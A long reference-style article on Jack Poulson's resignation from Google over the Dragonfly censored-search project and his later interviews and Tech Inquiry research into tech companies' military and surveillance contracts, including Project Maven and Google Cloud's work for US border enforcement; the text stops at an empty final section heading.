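# Jack Poulson's interviews on tech militarization and dissent, 2018 onward

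## Who Jack Poulson is and where he has been interviewed

Jack Poulson is a mathematician and independent journalist who resigned from Google's artificial intelligence division in August 2018 over Dragonfly, the company's secret project to build a search engine that met Chinese censorship and surveillance demands. In 2019 he and four others formed Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that publishes and analyzes government contracting records. Since 2023 he has also run *All-Source Intelligence*, a Substack newsletter on technology and national security. Reporters, podcasters and peace campaigners have interviewed him about his resignation and later work. Most of the interviews after 2019 concern tech militarization, in which technology companies come to supply armed forces and intelligence agencies with weapons, surveillance and computing.

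### From applied mathematics to Tech Inquiry

Poulson completed a PhD in computational and applied mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2012, according to the biography in Disruption Network Institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, which lists him as a research fellow. He then became an assistant professor of computational science and engineering at Georgia Tech, and later of mathematics at Stanford. While moving into those posts, he did contract work on data analytics for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, around the time Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of US mass surveillance. In *Forget Bellingcat. Meet a Real "Open Source" Watchdog*, a Racket News Q&A with the journalist Matt Taibbi, Poulson recalled that his DARPA program manager had no interest in seriously discussing its ethics.

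Poulson left the university only partly because of surveillance. He told Taibbi that his preference for writing open source software and publishing in open access journals had begun to irritate colleagues, and that deep learning was taking the research money in a field built on physics simulation. So he went to Google to work on recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to see.

Poulson started at Google in May 2016, as The Intercept reported, and worked at the Mountain View headquarters until July 2017, when he moved to the Toronto office. His job was to make search more accurate, in an area called "international query analysis". His last day was 31 August 2018, when he was 32. Some later accounts put his resignation in September, when the news came out. One is IET's *Jack Poulson on censorship* (2019), the listing for a recorded event at the Institution of Engineering and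 Technology, a British professional body.

After leaving, Poulson wrote to US senators about his concerns, according to the whistleblower-support group AIWI. In 2019, Stanford's Hoover Institution invited him to a closed discussion. He told Taibbi that senior military and intelligence officials, including a four-star general, questioned him there about why technology workers should have a right to refuse weapons and surveillance work. He began requesting copies of Pentagon contracts right after the discussion.

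Poulson and four others founded Tech Inquiry that summer. IOL's *Meet the former Google employee, who is connecting the dots*, a shortened reprint of a Fast Company profile, names the others: Irene Knapp and Laura Nolan, who had also been dissidents at Google; the anti-surveillance advocate Liz O'Sullivan; and the technology consultant Shauna Gordon-McKeon. Poulson ran the organization full time and without pay. He told the Guardian in 2019 that the aim was "informed consent," meaning that people in the industry should know when what they build could lead to deaths or suppress human rights. Tech Brew quoted the remark in 2021.

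The newsletter began around April 2023 as All-Source Intelligence Fusion. Poulson told Taibbi he wanted its style to resemble that of a Reuters wire story. He was still publishing in late October 2026, when he covered an Espionage Act case in *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release* (2026).

### Dragonfly and Project Maven

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then closed it, citing Chinese government efforts to limit speech, block websites and hack Gmail accounts. Dragonfly, a search app for Android phones, would have returned the company to China. It was designed to remove material on subjects such as political dissidents, democracy, human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew of it before The Intercept exposed it in early August 2018. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding an ombudsman and more openness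 about what they were building.

Google's executives called the work exploratory. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that October that the company did not know whether it could or would launch such a product, and that the prototype could answer more than 99 percent of queries. A clash with Google's privacy team had reportedly effectively ended the project by December 2018, though some employees believed in March 2019 that work was continuing. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had terminated it. He did not rule out a return to Chinese search, saying only that Google would consult "key stakeholders" first.

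Project Maven, a Pentagon program, predates the Dragonfly scandal. In April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, began assembling a team to bring machine learning into the Pentagon's existing systems, according to Maaser and Verlaan's article for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, a left-wing German political foundation. Maven uses AI to pick out objects of interest in more drone surveillance footage than analysts could watch. Google was one of the commercial partners. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter to Pichai asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt*.

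Google decided not to renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons. Paul Scharre, a security analyst whom Maaser and Verlaan quote, disputed the protesters' description of the work, saying in 2018 that the military did not use TensorFlow, the Google software involved, in weapons systems. Google also faced criticism for leaving Maven while building a search engine for China, which the investor Peter Thiel called "seemingly treasonous." General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar complaint.

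The program continued without Google, and other technology companies took up the work. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in May, in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google had a new Pentagon AI contract and that its employees now appeared to have little leverage.

Poulson resigned from Google over Dragonfly, although he often talks about Maven. He was at Google during the Maven campaign but, by his own later account, stayed out of it because he feared damaging a career he had only just moved into. Laura Nolan was the Tech Inquiry founder who left Google over Maven.

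Maven also shows why Poulson's later work depends so heavily on government records. Procurement records are public data on what governments buy, from whom and for how much. Google doesn't appear in the federal procurement records for Maven, Poulson said in Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020), because it worked under another contractor, ECS Federal. A request for US government documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) can reveal more, including a contract's statement of work, which describes what the supplier will do.

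### The interviews

Poulson told Taibbi that he had never spoken to a journalist before he resigned, and that the attention caught him unprepared. He mostly avoided it, which was easier because he lived in Canada and had no smartphone. That may be one reason so few broadcast interviews from 2018 and 2019 can be confirmed. The most clearly confirmed is a 50-minute recorded event at the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

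Journalists sought Poulson out as soon as he resigned, and he told Maaser and Verlaan that the group spent about its first year and a half entirely on talking to the press. The later mainstream interviews that can be confirmed come from the years of contract research that followed. Marketplace, an American public radio business program, interviewed him about subcontracts in July 2020. Fast Company profiled him in October 2021, and the opening of that piece, reposted by the American campaign group ACRE, credits "Silicon Valley dissidents" with forming Tech Inquiry. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, interviewed him on its morning program while he was in the country to speak at a Canterbury University workshop (*Tech companies are evolving into military contractors*, 2023).

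His other interviewers have had clearer political positions. Podchaser's *Tech Militarism and Project Maven with Jack Poulson* (2021) lists an episode of researcher Michael Kwet's podcast, Tech Empire, recorded after Tech Inquiry published a long report on Maven. Lucas Maaser of the International Peace Bureau, a disarmament organization, then interviewed him for what became Maaser and Verlaan's article. Taibbi introduced him to Racket News readers as nearly the opposite of Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group that Taibbi considers too close to the security agencies.

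Glenn Greenwald, who helped report the Snowden leaks, has had Poulson on his online show System Update at least twice. Greenwald (2024), in *U.S./Russia Tensions Escalate to Most Dangerous Levels Yet; Julian Assange Finally Free*, announced Poulson and the journalist Lee Fang as guests to discuss Israeli influence operations in the United States. acTVism Munich's *Israeli Online Sabotage Campaign REVEALED* (2025) covers the second appearance, which was about leaked Israeli emails. Parallax Views' *Zero Dark Gaza* (2025), a podcast episode about security contractors working with the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, came between the two.

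| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Format | Main subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2018 | The Intercept | News article built on an interview | Dragonfly and his resignation | Full text |
| 18 July 2019 (published) | IET | Recorded event, 50 minutes | Dragonfly and state censorship | Description |
| 16 July 2020 | Marketplace, Jack Stewart | Radio interview | Military and police subcontracts | Edited transcript |
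| October 2021 | Fast Company | Magazine profile | Tech Inquiry and its founders | Shortened text at IOL |
| 11 October 2021 | Tech Empire, Michael Kwet | Podcast | Project Maven | Description at Podchaser |
| Undated, after the Tech Empire episode | Lucas Maaser, International Peace Bureau | Recorded interview | Contract research, cloud computing, Europe | Transcript; quotations in Maaser and Verlaan |
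| 30 August 2023 | RNZ, Nine to Noon | Radio interview | Technology companies as military contractors | Description |
| About September 2023 | Racket News, Matt Taibbi | Published Q&A | His career; surveillance contractors | Text |
| 24 June 2024 | System Update, Greenwald | Online video, with Lee Fang | Israeli influence operations | Host's introduction; the rest is for subscribers |
| 6 August 2025 | Parallax Views, J.G. Michael | Podcast | Gaza aid contractors | Description |
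| 23 September 2025 (on YouTube) | System Update, Glenn Greenwald | Online video | Leaked emails of Benny Gantz, a former Israeli military chief | Transcript by acTVism Munich |

The date for Taibbi's Q&A is inferred from Poulson's reference to a contractors' event "last Monday". Taibbi dates that event to 11 September, which fell on a Monday in 2023.

About half of these interviews can be quoted at length, and their wording is not equally reliable. Marketplace edited its transcript. Maaser's conversation with Poulson survives in a rough transcript full of misheard names, and Maaser and Verlaan smoothed the sentences for print. They also attributed to unnamed "observers" Poulson's remark that American companies' part in GAIA-X, a European cloud computing project, should "raise an eyebrow" in Europe.

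The 2025 System Update transcript needs the most care. acTVism Munich warns that it may contain errors, and its editors also corrected Poulson himself. He said an American media executive was interested in "supporting" the movement to boycott Israel, and the editors inserted "surveilling", so quoting only his spoken words would reverse his meaning.

Where only a description of an episode survives, the wording is mostly the broadcaster's. The phrase "militarized aid complex" comes from the title of the Parallax Views episode and cannot safely be attributed to Poulson. RNZ's summary is a little more useful because it directly attributes to him the view that technology companies are increasingly evolving into military contractors.

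The interviewers were mostly sympathetic and seldom pressed him hard. Stewart came closest on Marketplace, objecting that people already knew big technology companies did defense work and asking what difference the new numbers made. Poulson answered that he wanted a measure for each company because Palantir and Anduril, both known for military work, were drawing attention away from larger and quieter suppliers. Greenwald asked whether anyone had raised legitimate doubts about the leaked emails. Poulson said that everything he could check had proved true and that nobody he had contacted for comment had denied the emails were genuine. No company or official answers him during an interview in any of the surviving texts. The Intercept asked Google for a response in 2018 and got none.

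Poulson also publishes his own journalism, which he often presents in the interviews. *Legislators should support whistle-blower protections to prevent limitations on collective action* (Poulson, 2019) is an extract from an essay he wrote for The New York Times in April 2019. For The American Prospect he wrote *Learning about the Pentagon's drone program through FOIA requests and public filings*. His June 2024 appearance on System Update came the day he and Fang published an investigation with The Guardian. On 3 July 2025 he and Jessica Le Masurier published "Blood for Food", a report on American contractors in Gaza, in partnership with the broadcaster France 24. The Parallax Views episode on Gaza contractors followed about a month later.

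## Why he resigned over Dragonfly, and how he later retold it

Poulson gave four reasons for leaving Google in 2018. He said Dragonfly would censor what people in China could find and expose their searches to the security agencies. He also said it broke AI principles that Google had just published and would invite other governments to make similar demands. His last reason was that an employee who stayed and held shares in the company would be complicit.

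### The case he made in 2018

Poulson hadn't worked on Dragonfly and, like most of Google, learned of it from the news on 1 August. Employees then searched the company's source code, most of which any engineer could read, and found parts of the project that hadn't been hidden. On 24 September he described some of them in a letter to senators, which appears in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025), the printed record of a 2018 hearing. A blacklist of search terms contained "human rights" in English, the Mandarin for "student protest" and "Nobel prize", and many phrases involving Xi Jinping. Other code limited air quality results to data approved by the Chinese government. A prototype interface would have let a Chinese joint venture company look up a user's searches by phone number.

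The phone numbers mattered because the data would be stored in mainland China. Poulson told The Intercept that Chinese security agencies, which target activists and journalists, would have access to anything Google stored there. The Intercept (2018) reported in November that Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer assigned to Dragonfly, had already warned executives that people could be interrogated or detained for looking up banned information. In an April essay for The New York Times, *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector* (2019), Poulson recalled a similar case, in which Yahoo had given Chinese police the account details of the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. The Dragonfly code shows only what a prototype could do, not the terms on which Google would have handed over data, and Poulson complained that the company's leaders never explained those terms.

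His letter to the senators also alleged "a catastrophic failure of the internal privacy review process", and passed on one reviewer's description of the process as actively subverted. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* gave a fuller account from unnamed sources, who said privacy reviewers had approved parts of the code after hearing that it didn't involve user data. When the reviewers looked again in August, they found that it linked searches to phone numbers and tracked users' movements, and they concluded that colleagues had deliberately misled them. Four people who had worked on the project later told the same outlet that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, and other executives had shut privacy and security staff out of key meetings. According to AIWI's *Jack Poulson*, Google's director of security and privacy said she had seen no sidelining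 at all, and the company said its privacy reviews were not negotiable. Her on-the-record account conflicts with those of Zunger, who spoke under his own name, and several anonymous insiders.

Poulson's second reason for resigning was based on the wording of Google's AI principles. The company had promised not to "design or deploy" any technology whose "purpose" went against widely accepted human rights or international law. Because the promise covered design, Poulson argued, it made almost no difference whether Dragonfly would ever launch. He also worried about timing. In an interview excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company's secretive China search project*, he said that once a product is ready, the decision has already passed from the engineers to a small group of people.

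Poulson's argument is weakest in its use of the word "purpose", because Google could have replied that a search engine exists to find information and that censorship is a legal condition of offering one in China. Poulson relied instead on the agreement of 14 human rights organizations that had written to Pichai, and said he was offended that Google gave their view no weight. The phone number lookup is harder than the blacklist to excuse as a condition of offering search, because it does nothing for the person searching.

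In his resignation letter, Poulson argued that Dragonfly could set a precedent, warning of an "all-too-real possibility" that other nations would use Google's concessions in China to press their own security demands. Once a company has built a surveillance tool for one government, it can no longer tell others that it doesn't build them. Dragonfly never launched, so his warning was never tested. By 2019 he was describing a different kind of precedent, in which companies learn from what other companies get away with. His example was Cisco, which members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement had sued for allegedly building a system to help Beijing suppress them. Early rulings had gone against the plaintiffs, and he wrote that the failure to punish Cisco had cleared the way for other American firms. He offered no evidence that any of those firms had taken the lawsuit into account.

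Complicity was the most personal of his four reasons. Poulson said he could not "be complicit as a shareholder and citizen of the company", and in his letter he wrote of both contributing to the harm and profiting from it. He had some reason to worry that his own work contributed. He improved search across many languages, and at first didn't think this research could be related to Dragonfly. Then he noticed that someone had added Chinese to his project's list of languages, according to The New York Times' *Tech Workers Now Want to Know* (2018). He said most people at a large company don't know the full scope of what they are building.

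The point about profit applies more widely, to every employee who owns shares, whatever their job. Poulson accepted something close to that conclusion. He told The Intercept that resigning was the proper response to a serious ethical disagreement, and that he was surprised by "how little solidarity" there was. He believed he was one of about five people to leave over Dragonfly. A list circulating inside Google had seven names, but it covered resignations over a broader concern, the lack of corporate transparency.

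### The replies from colleagues, Google and John Hennessy

Some colleagues told Poulson to wait, because Google might still reverse the decision. He answered that he would have no chance of changing it once the company had made it, whereas resigning first had "some chance of impact." His colleagues were right that Google could change course. In his 2019 essay, Poulson credited the project's only major setback to the privacy team "standing up to management", and those were people who had stayed. Fortune (2019) also gave employees part of the credit when Google confirmed the project's end. If everyone had followed his rule that a person with a serious objection should resign, the reviewers who did most to stop Dragonfly would have left. But resigning let him give the Senate details from the source code under his own name, which a current employee could hardly have done.

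Google mostly declined to discuss the substance. The Intercept (2018) reported on 17 August that Pichai had told a staff meeting the day before that he would be transparent as the company got closer to having "a plan of record", and that the co-founder Sergey Brin had said he knew nothing of Dragonfly until the press exposed it. In a letter of 28 August, which Human Rights Watch (2018) published, the rights groups complained that Google refused to answer questions because the reports came from leaks. By September the company had settled on telling Gizmodo and others that it was "not close to launching" a search product in China.

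Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, repeated that line to the Senate Commerce Committee on 26 September. When Senator Ted Cruz pressed him, he confirmed that Dragonfly existed but said he was "not clear on the contours" of the project. Poulson later wrote that Enright had pleaded ignorance, which is fair about the project's scope but omits that Enright confirmed it existed. Enright also said his team would be very actively engaged in a privacy review if a launch were close, but this didn't address the allegation in Poulson's letter that a review had already gone wrong.

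Pichai offered a more substantial defense in October, when he said Google could answer more than 99 percent of queries. "We wanted to learn what it would look like if Google were in China," he added, as Fortune (2018) reported. Poulson responded that human rights and basic political speech are not an edge case a company can ignore. The percentage also doesn't account for surveillance, since a system that ties searches to phone numbers does so for harmless queries too.

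In November 2018, John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that anybody doing business in China "compromises some of their core values" (Bloomberg News, *Alphabet chairman struggles with Google CEO's China strategy*, 2018). He said he didn't know whether Chinese citizens might be better off with a capable search engine, even a partly censored one, than with a poor one, and he did not defend Dragonfly outright.

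Poulson replied in December with an article for The Intercept. He objected that discussion of Dragonfly kept drifting from "concrete, indefensible details toward the vague language of difficult compromise", and he again described the blacklist, the air quality code and the phone numbers. This is a good answer to the remark about core values, because knowing that every company compromises doesn't tell us which compromises are acceptable. It is a weaker answer to the question about Chinese users, because Poulson never compared Dragonfly with the search engines they already had. He came closest with the air quality code, which he said put people's health at risk. A search engine that conceals pollution can leave its users worse off even if it does everything else very well.

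### The resignation in later tellings

According to Poulson's 2018 accounts, the staff meeting on 16 August ended without what he considered a real answer. On 20 August he posted a six-page letter, which he described as his two weeks' notice, on an internal network that most employees could read. He spent his remaining time handing over projects and meeting increasingly senior managers. On his second-to-last evening, which would have been 30 August, he met Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. The next day he worked late and left his badge and laptop in an empty office. He wrote that he had no plan to speak to reporters until he read an interview promoting Hennessy's book, in which Hennessy said there were forms of censorship almost everywhere in the world. The Intercept published Poulson's story on 13 September.

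Later versions compress this sequence and shift its emphasis.

| Telling | How he resigned | The meeting with Dean |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept, September 2018 | Decided in mid-August; last day 31 August | Absent |
| Letter to senators, 24 September 2018 | "Compelled to resign" on 31 August | Absent |
| The New York Times, October 2018 | Quit the day after meeting Dean | "Last month", which would be September |
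| The Intercept, December 2018 | Gave two weeks' notice before the meeting | On his second-to-last evening |
| The New York Times essay, April 2019 | Argued for a month, "resignation letter in hand" | Unnamed executives only |
| Racket News, 2023 | Wrote a "conditional resignation letter", then resigned the day after the meeting | Obtained by means of the letter |

Most of the dates are consistent. If "resigned" means "left", a meeting on 30 August and a departure on 31 August fit both the 2018 and 2023 versions. The October article's "last month" does not fit, and is probably a mistake or left over from a draft written in September.

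The versions differ more on whether Poulson had already made up his mind when he met Dean. In his December 2018 account, he was already working out his notice. In 2023 he told Taibbi that he had used a conditional letter to fight his way up to Dean, and in that version he resigned in response to what Dean said. The letter gives some support for "conditional", since it called on executives to meet the demands of an employee petition on ethics. But it also said "I am forced to resign", with no condition attached. Perhaps he had given notice and would have withdrawn it if Google had answered him, though he doesn't quite say so in any of these accounts.

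Poulson had told the senators plainly in his letter that he did not discover Dragonfly, but the 2021 Fast Company profile, which ACRE reposted in full, could suggest that he did. It says that he "encountered source code" for Dragonfly containing a blacklist with the term "human rights". He had already disclosed the blacklist in that letter to the senators.

Poulson is the only source for Dean's side of the conversation. Dean did not respond to The New York Times in 2018, and Google declined to comment. In Poulson's October 2018 version, Dean said that Google complied with surveillance requests from the US government and asked whether it should leave the American market in protest. He also showed Poulson a draft company email arguing against complete transparency toward employees. In December, Poulson added that Dean had compared Chinese surveillance to warrants under the Foreign Intelligence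 Surveillance Act, which are secret orders for national security investigations, and had said that Google would censor only a small number of queries. The 2023 version keeps the comparison and adds that Dean "didn't dispute" that Google might turn over information on Chinese citizens who searched for "human rights". This detail is more damaging than anything in the earlier versions, but it does not mean that Dean confirmed the possibility.

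The comparison with American warrants is the most consistent part of the story, but it is a weak defense because it shows that Google may have faced the same problem in two countries. Poulson later spent most of his time investigating the problem in the United States.

### His doubts about criticizing China

Some of Poulson's allies against Dragonfly had different reasons from his. At the September 2018 hearing, Cruz asked Enright whether it worried him that more than twice as many Google employees had protested against working with the US military as against censorship in China. Cruz was using the Dragonfly protest to criticize the people who had opposed Maven. About a week later, Vice President Mike Pence demanded an end to Dragonfly in a speech. In his December article, Poulson cited both men as evidence of how evasive Google had been, and expressed no unease about their support.

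By 2021 he was more wary. He told Fast Company that Republicans had, if anything, cared about the issue more than Democrats. "From my perspective, I was criticizing Google," he said, but he was sure that many people had supported him because the criticism included China. Two years later he told Racket News that US media and politicians filtered and amplified the subject so selectively that discussing American companies and the Chinese government had come to feel "more destructive than helpful."

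This was a judgment about the effect of speaking out. He did not withdraw what he had said about Dragonfly, and in the same interview he again described it as a search engine tailored to Chinese censorship and surveillance. He also said he had learned that morning that China's Ministry of State Security was citing his research on an American phone-tracking company. The news shocked him, but he said that being comfortable with both that citation and his whistleblowing about China was a sign of his objectivity.

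Poulson's other reasons concerned the groups he had worked with. He said that even the more radical ones insisted on funding their collaborations with money from American billionaires, particularly eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He also said he had learned from US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks that at least two small human rights organizations among his partners "had a history of secretly informing to the U.S. embassy in Beijing."

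Poulson named neither the organizations nor the cables in his interview with Taibbi, so a reader cannot check the claim from the interview alone. "Informing" is his word for the contact. Human rights groups often brief diplomats in the hope of getting help for prisoners or dissidents, and a cable gives the embassy's account of such a conversation. Poulson did not say what the two groups passed on or whether the people they were discussing knew about it, and how serious the charge is depends on both.

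## Tech Inquiry and the case that cloud and AI companies are military contractors

Poulson told Maaser that when Tech Inquiry was still mostly talking to journalists about human rights, its members, though former Google engineers, were "about as Luddite as you could be". By 2021 the group was processing contracting records from five countries. Poulson attributes the change to what he heard from senior American officials.

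### The Hoover meeting

The 2019 discussion at the Hoover Institution was called "Track II", diplomats' term for unofficial talks. It followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Poulson names none of the officials. In his essay for The American Prospect, he described several such closed meetings, where he served as "the face for the disgruntled U.S. tech worker". When he pleaded for American companies to protect human rights abroad, a senior official who later joined the board of an AI defense contractor called this "idealism", apparently without meaning it as an insult.

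Poulson concluded that the officials he met cared little about human rights. He told Maaser that they cared more about "maintaining a close military relationship with the US tech companies". His conclusion relies on his memory of private conversations, and people who work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could be expected to put that relationship first. According to IOL, he doubted that he had changed anyone's mind, but he learned who attended such meetings and how they were connected. His early FOIA requests concerned the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works much like a venture capital fund.

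### From a search term to a contract

Poulson told Maaser that he searched procurement records almost every day for terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition". He then matched each supplier's contracting identifier to a website and identified the supplier's parent company, subsidiaries and investors, to see whether a large technology company was behind it. Sometimes he tracked a single agency's purchases instead. He found this way that the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces US sanctions, was buying from Babel Street, a company that sells phone location data.

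Tech Inquiry's search tool applies the recommender technique from his Google work to contractors. Poulson's *Easy as PAI* (2021) lists the data behind it:

- the agencies a company sells to, its subcontractors, and the wording and product codes of its contracts
- the words on its website
- links that people entered and weighted by hand, such as who funds a nonprofit or startup

A user who knows Palantir can find less familiar companies that resemble it, such as Black Cape or Fivecast. The resemblance is only a lead, and Poulson admitted that most of this exploring produces nothing interesting.

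To read a contract, Poulson files a FOIA request citing its identifying code from the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's purchasing database. He wrote in The American Prospect that after a year of follow-up calls, and sometimes a fee of several hundred dollars, the requester has about an even chance of getting heavily redacted documents. By 2023 he was filing hundreds of requests a year.

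*Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) ranked technology companies using four and a half years of federal contracts and subcontracts. Marketplace reported totals of more than 5,000 subcontracts for Microsoft and several hundred each for Amazon and Google. The data needs careful reading even before a request goes in, because a count like this treats an office software license the same as a targeting system.

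Some entries in the official database are false. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* (2026), Poulson described two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI that a security researcher had planted there and reported. Years earlier, Poulson had found a fraudulent $1 billion subcontract from Palantir to Palantir.

### Google Cloud at the border

The public summary of a contract can contain almost no detail. tribecca's *CBP Google Cloud Contract 2019* (2020) is a request, filed through the records website MuckRock, for US Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) contract with a reseller, Thundercat Technology. The description in the request was little more than "GOOGLE CLOUD LICENSES".

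Tech Inquiry obtained much more detail on a Thundercat deal that CBP accepted in August 2020, and The Intercept (2020) published the story that October. According to the statement of work, CBP's innovation team planned to use Google Cloud for projects including translation, language processing and "Andril image camera". CBP confirmed that "Andril" meant Anduril, whose towers on the Mexican border automatically detect people and vehicles. The statement of work also listed Google's machine-learning tools among the features CBP wanted, but did not specify what the tools would do with Anduril's images.

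Google declined to comment. On 30 October its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, told employees who had asked that Google was "not working on any projects associated with immigration enforcement at the southern border", Elias (2020) reported for CNBC in *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian tells employees it isn't helping with virtual border wall*. Kurian acknowledged that the statement of work included "a lengthy list of programs the agency may be testing", but said Google had spoken to CBP and "they have confirmed that they are not testing our products for those purposes".

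Poulson's later account is less precise than the documents. He told Maaser that Thundercat planned to use Google's AI on "thermal imagery" from Anduril, and that Kurian "outright denied" what was in the statement of work. The passage The Intercept quoted mentions only an "image camera", and CBP's own team planned to use the AI, while Thundercat was the seller. Kurian accepted that the list existed but denied that CBP was testing Google's products for border enforcement.

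Both the document and the denial could be accurate. A statement of work describes what the buyer intends, and CBP may have dropped the Anduril project or never started it. The contract proves that the agency bought Google's services through a reseller with that use in mind. Proving that border images reached Google's servers would require evidence such as system logs or an admission from CBP. Kurian's denial is also weak evidence, because he was repeating what the customer had told him. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google defends CBP work after employees question contract* quotes Jacinta Gonzalez of Mijente, a group that opposed Trump's border policies, objecting that "we simply cannot take CBP's word for it".

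Five years later, The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025) described more detailed plans. CBP was upgrading 50 older towers in Arizona, with up to 100 cameras, so that software from IBM and Equitus could detect people and vehicles. Google's cloud would collect the video data and host the Equitus software. These towers came from the Israeli company Elbit, so the plans don't show what happened with Anduril in 2020, but they do make it hard for Google to repeat Kurian's assurance. Google executive Jim Kelly replied that Google Cloud was not on the contract and that customers could buy its off-the-shelf products "much like they might use a mobile network".

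### Whether cloud computing is neutral

Kelly's comparison resembles the one Poulson had attacked in the Maaser interview. Poulson said that after Maven, companies treated cloud computing as morally neutral. He wanted to show that supplying it to armies and intelligence agencies is "not just the equivalent of selling them a pile of steel".

His main reason was that companies build and advertise features for these customers. He had sat in on Amazon webinars and said that some marketed facial recognition and emotion recognition directly to the intelligence community. The eventual contract would probably mention only cloud computing. If his description is right, Amazon had reason to expect that an intelligence agency would use its cloud for facial recognition.

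The Intercept added a second reason in 2025. CBP needs a constant connection to Google's infrastructure, so Google could cut it off. A cloud company is still serving its customer whenever the customer uses the product, whereas steel and computer chips stay with the buyer after the sale. Poulson told Marketplace that Nvidia's processors had accelerated computing on many military drones, but Nvidia has no similar control over a chip it has already sold.

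The case for neutrality is that a company renting out general-purpose computing can't inspect everything its customers do, and many customers would rightly object if it tried. But Google can't easily combine this defense with Kurian's assurance, because if it doesn't know what CBP runs on its servers, it can't promise employees that none of it is immigration enforcement.

I think Poulson is still right about the steel, but not every cloud sale makes the seller complicit. Complicity depends on what the company knew and whether it adapted or promoted the product for the purpose, and the Thundercat papers don't establish either. Poulson raised this difficulty himself when he asked Maaser what means of accountability remain, apart from employees leaking internal messages, if a company can deny a use even after a FOIA release describes it.

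### Maven's suppliers after Google

Subcontracts also showed who had taken over Google's work on Maven. Google had worked through a company called ECS Federal, and Poulson's 2021 report covered three Maven contracts held by ECS, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. The Pentagon's inspector general later confirmed that ECS held three of the program's four contracts, according to C4ISRNET, and found that the Pentagon had not adequately documented its work on Maven.

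Microsoft was the largest subcontractor. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*, summarizing a Forbes article based on Poulson's analysis, put Microsoft's share at $30 million and Amazon's at $20 million. Their subcontracts didn't mention Maven, but others under the ECS deals did, and Poulson inferred that the two companies had been working on it too. The contracts are good evidence of who funded the work but weaker evidence of what each company built.

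Poulson told Fast Company that people should pay close attention to Google and other technology companies moving into weapons development, and that employees should have a voice in it. He also argued in The American Prospect that Google's connection to Maven had outlasted its contract. Two companies still on the program, Rebellion Defense and Orbital Insight, had backing from Google's parent company Alphabet and its former executive Eric Schmidt. Such an investment gives Alphabet an interest in the work without putting Google's engineers back on the project.

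Poulson's 2020 warning that Palantir and Anduril were distracting people from larger suppliers is less convincing now. Both Palantir and Anduril have since increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*. Palantir took over Maven, which Tom's Hardware described in 2026 as a $13 billion program.

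### Border surveillance, policing and location data

Poulson told Maaser that much military technology is "upstream" of what the Department of Homeland Security later uses at the border, and that it then reaches city police. He thought the peace movement missed this because it usually focused on war. His own example, New York's Domain Awareness System, only partly fits this pattern. Microsoft built the surveillance network with the city's police, and it then spread to other places, including Singapore. The IBM software in CBP's tower plans was a factory inspection product. These cases better support his remark in the same interview that technology companies are trying to sell their products everywhere.

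Phone location data also has many buyers. In September 2023 Poulson attended an industry day for Trident Spectre, a Navy special operations program that tests commercial technology, and published a list of 188 industry attendees. He told Racket News that the attendees included the location-data brokers Babel Street, Anomaly Six and Outlogic. One earlier Trident Spectre experiment combined ships' location beacons with phone locations taken from advertising data. Poulson suggested that this could work by detecting when a phone and a ship's beacon move together and then separate in mid-ocean, which probably means someone has tampered with the beacon.

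Poulson was more troubled by contracts the public knew as "countering disinformation" than by finding disguised ships, a use many people would accept. He had obtained copies of contracts between US special operations forces and Two Six Technologies, and said the military internally called the work "Tactical Information Warfare". By his account, it included large-scale social media surveillance, phone tracking and informant networks, which the company supported with a mass text-messaging system. He said the aim was partly to develop local narratives that would turn people against US adversaries such as China.

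Poulson argued that fighting disinformation and human trafficking had become the main public justifications for this surveillance industry. If he described the contracts accurately, Two Six's work under them went well beyond correcting falsehoods. But the contracts don't show whom the military targeted or whether the messages persuaded anyone, and the interview includes no reply from the company.

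### The case for military work

Supporters of military work worry more about rival countries gaining better weapons. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, blamed Google's withdrawal from Maven on "a fringe inside of their own company" and said the withdrawal risked empowering foreign adversaries in military AI. He dismissed concerns that the US government might abuse the technology. He also had a commercial interest, since The Intercept reported that Anduril quietly won a Maven contract while he was campaigning.

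Others point to practical benefits. CBP's tower program is meant to free agents from watching screens so they can concentrate on interdiction. During a live US raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, according to Lawfare, although more than half of the system's detections at the time were wrong.

Anduril's chair, Trae Stephens, answered engineers who say they never agreed to develop weapons by saying that his company tells job candidates, "You are signing up to build weapons." This disclosure meets Poulson's demand for informed consent far better than Google's handling of Maven did, though it does nothing for the people the weapons are used against.

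Poulson's closest reply to the argument about rivals was that it benefits those who make it. He told Maaser that talk of a "near peer adversary" helps the Pentagon increase its budget, while close ties to government help technology companies avoid regulation. He may well be right, but the threat could still be real.

### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

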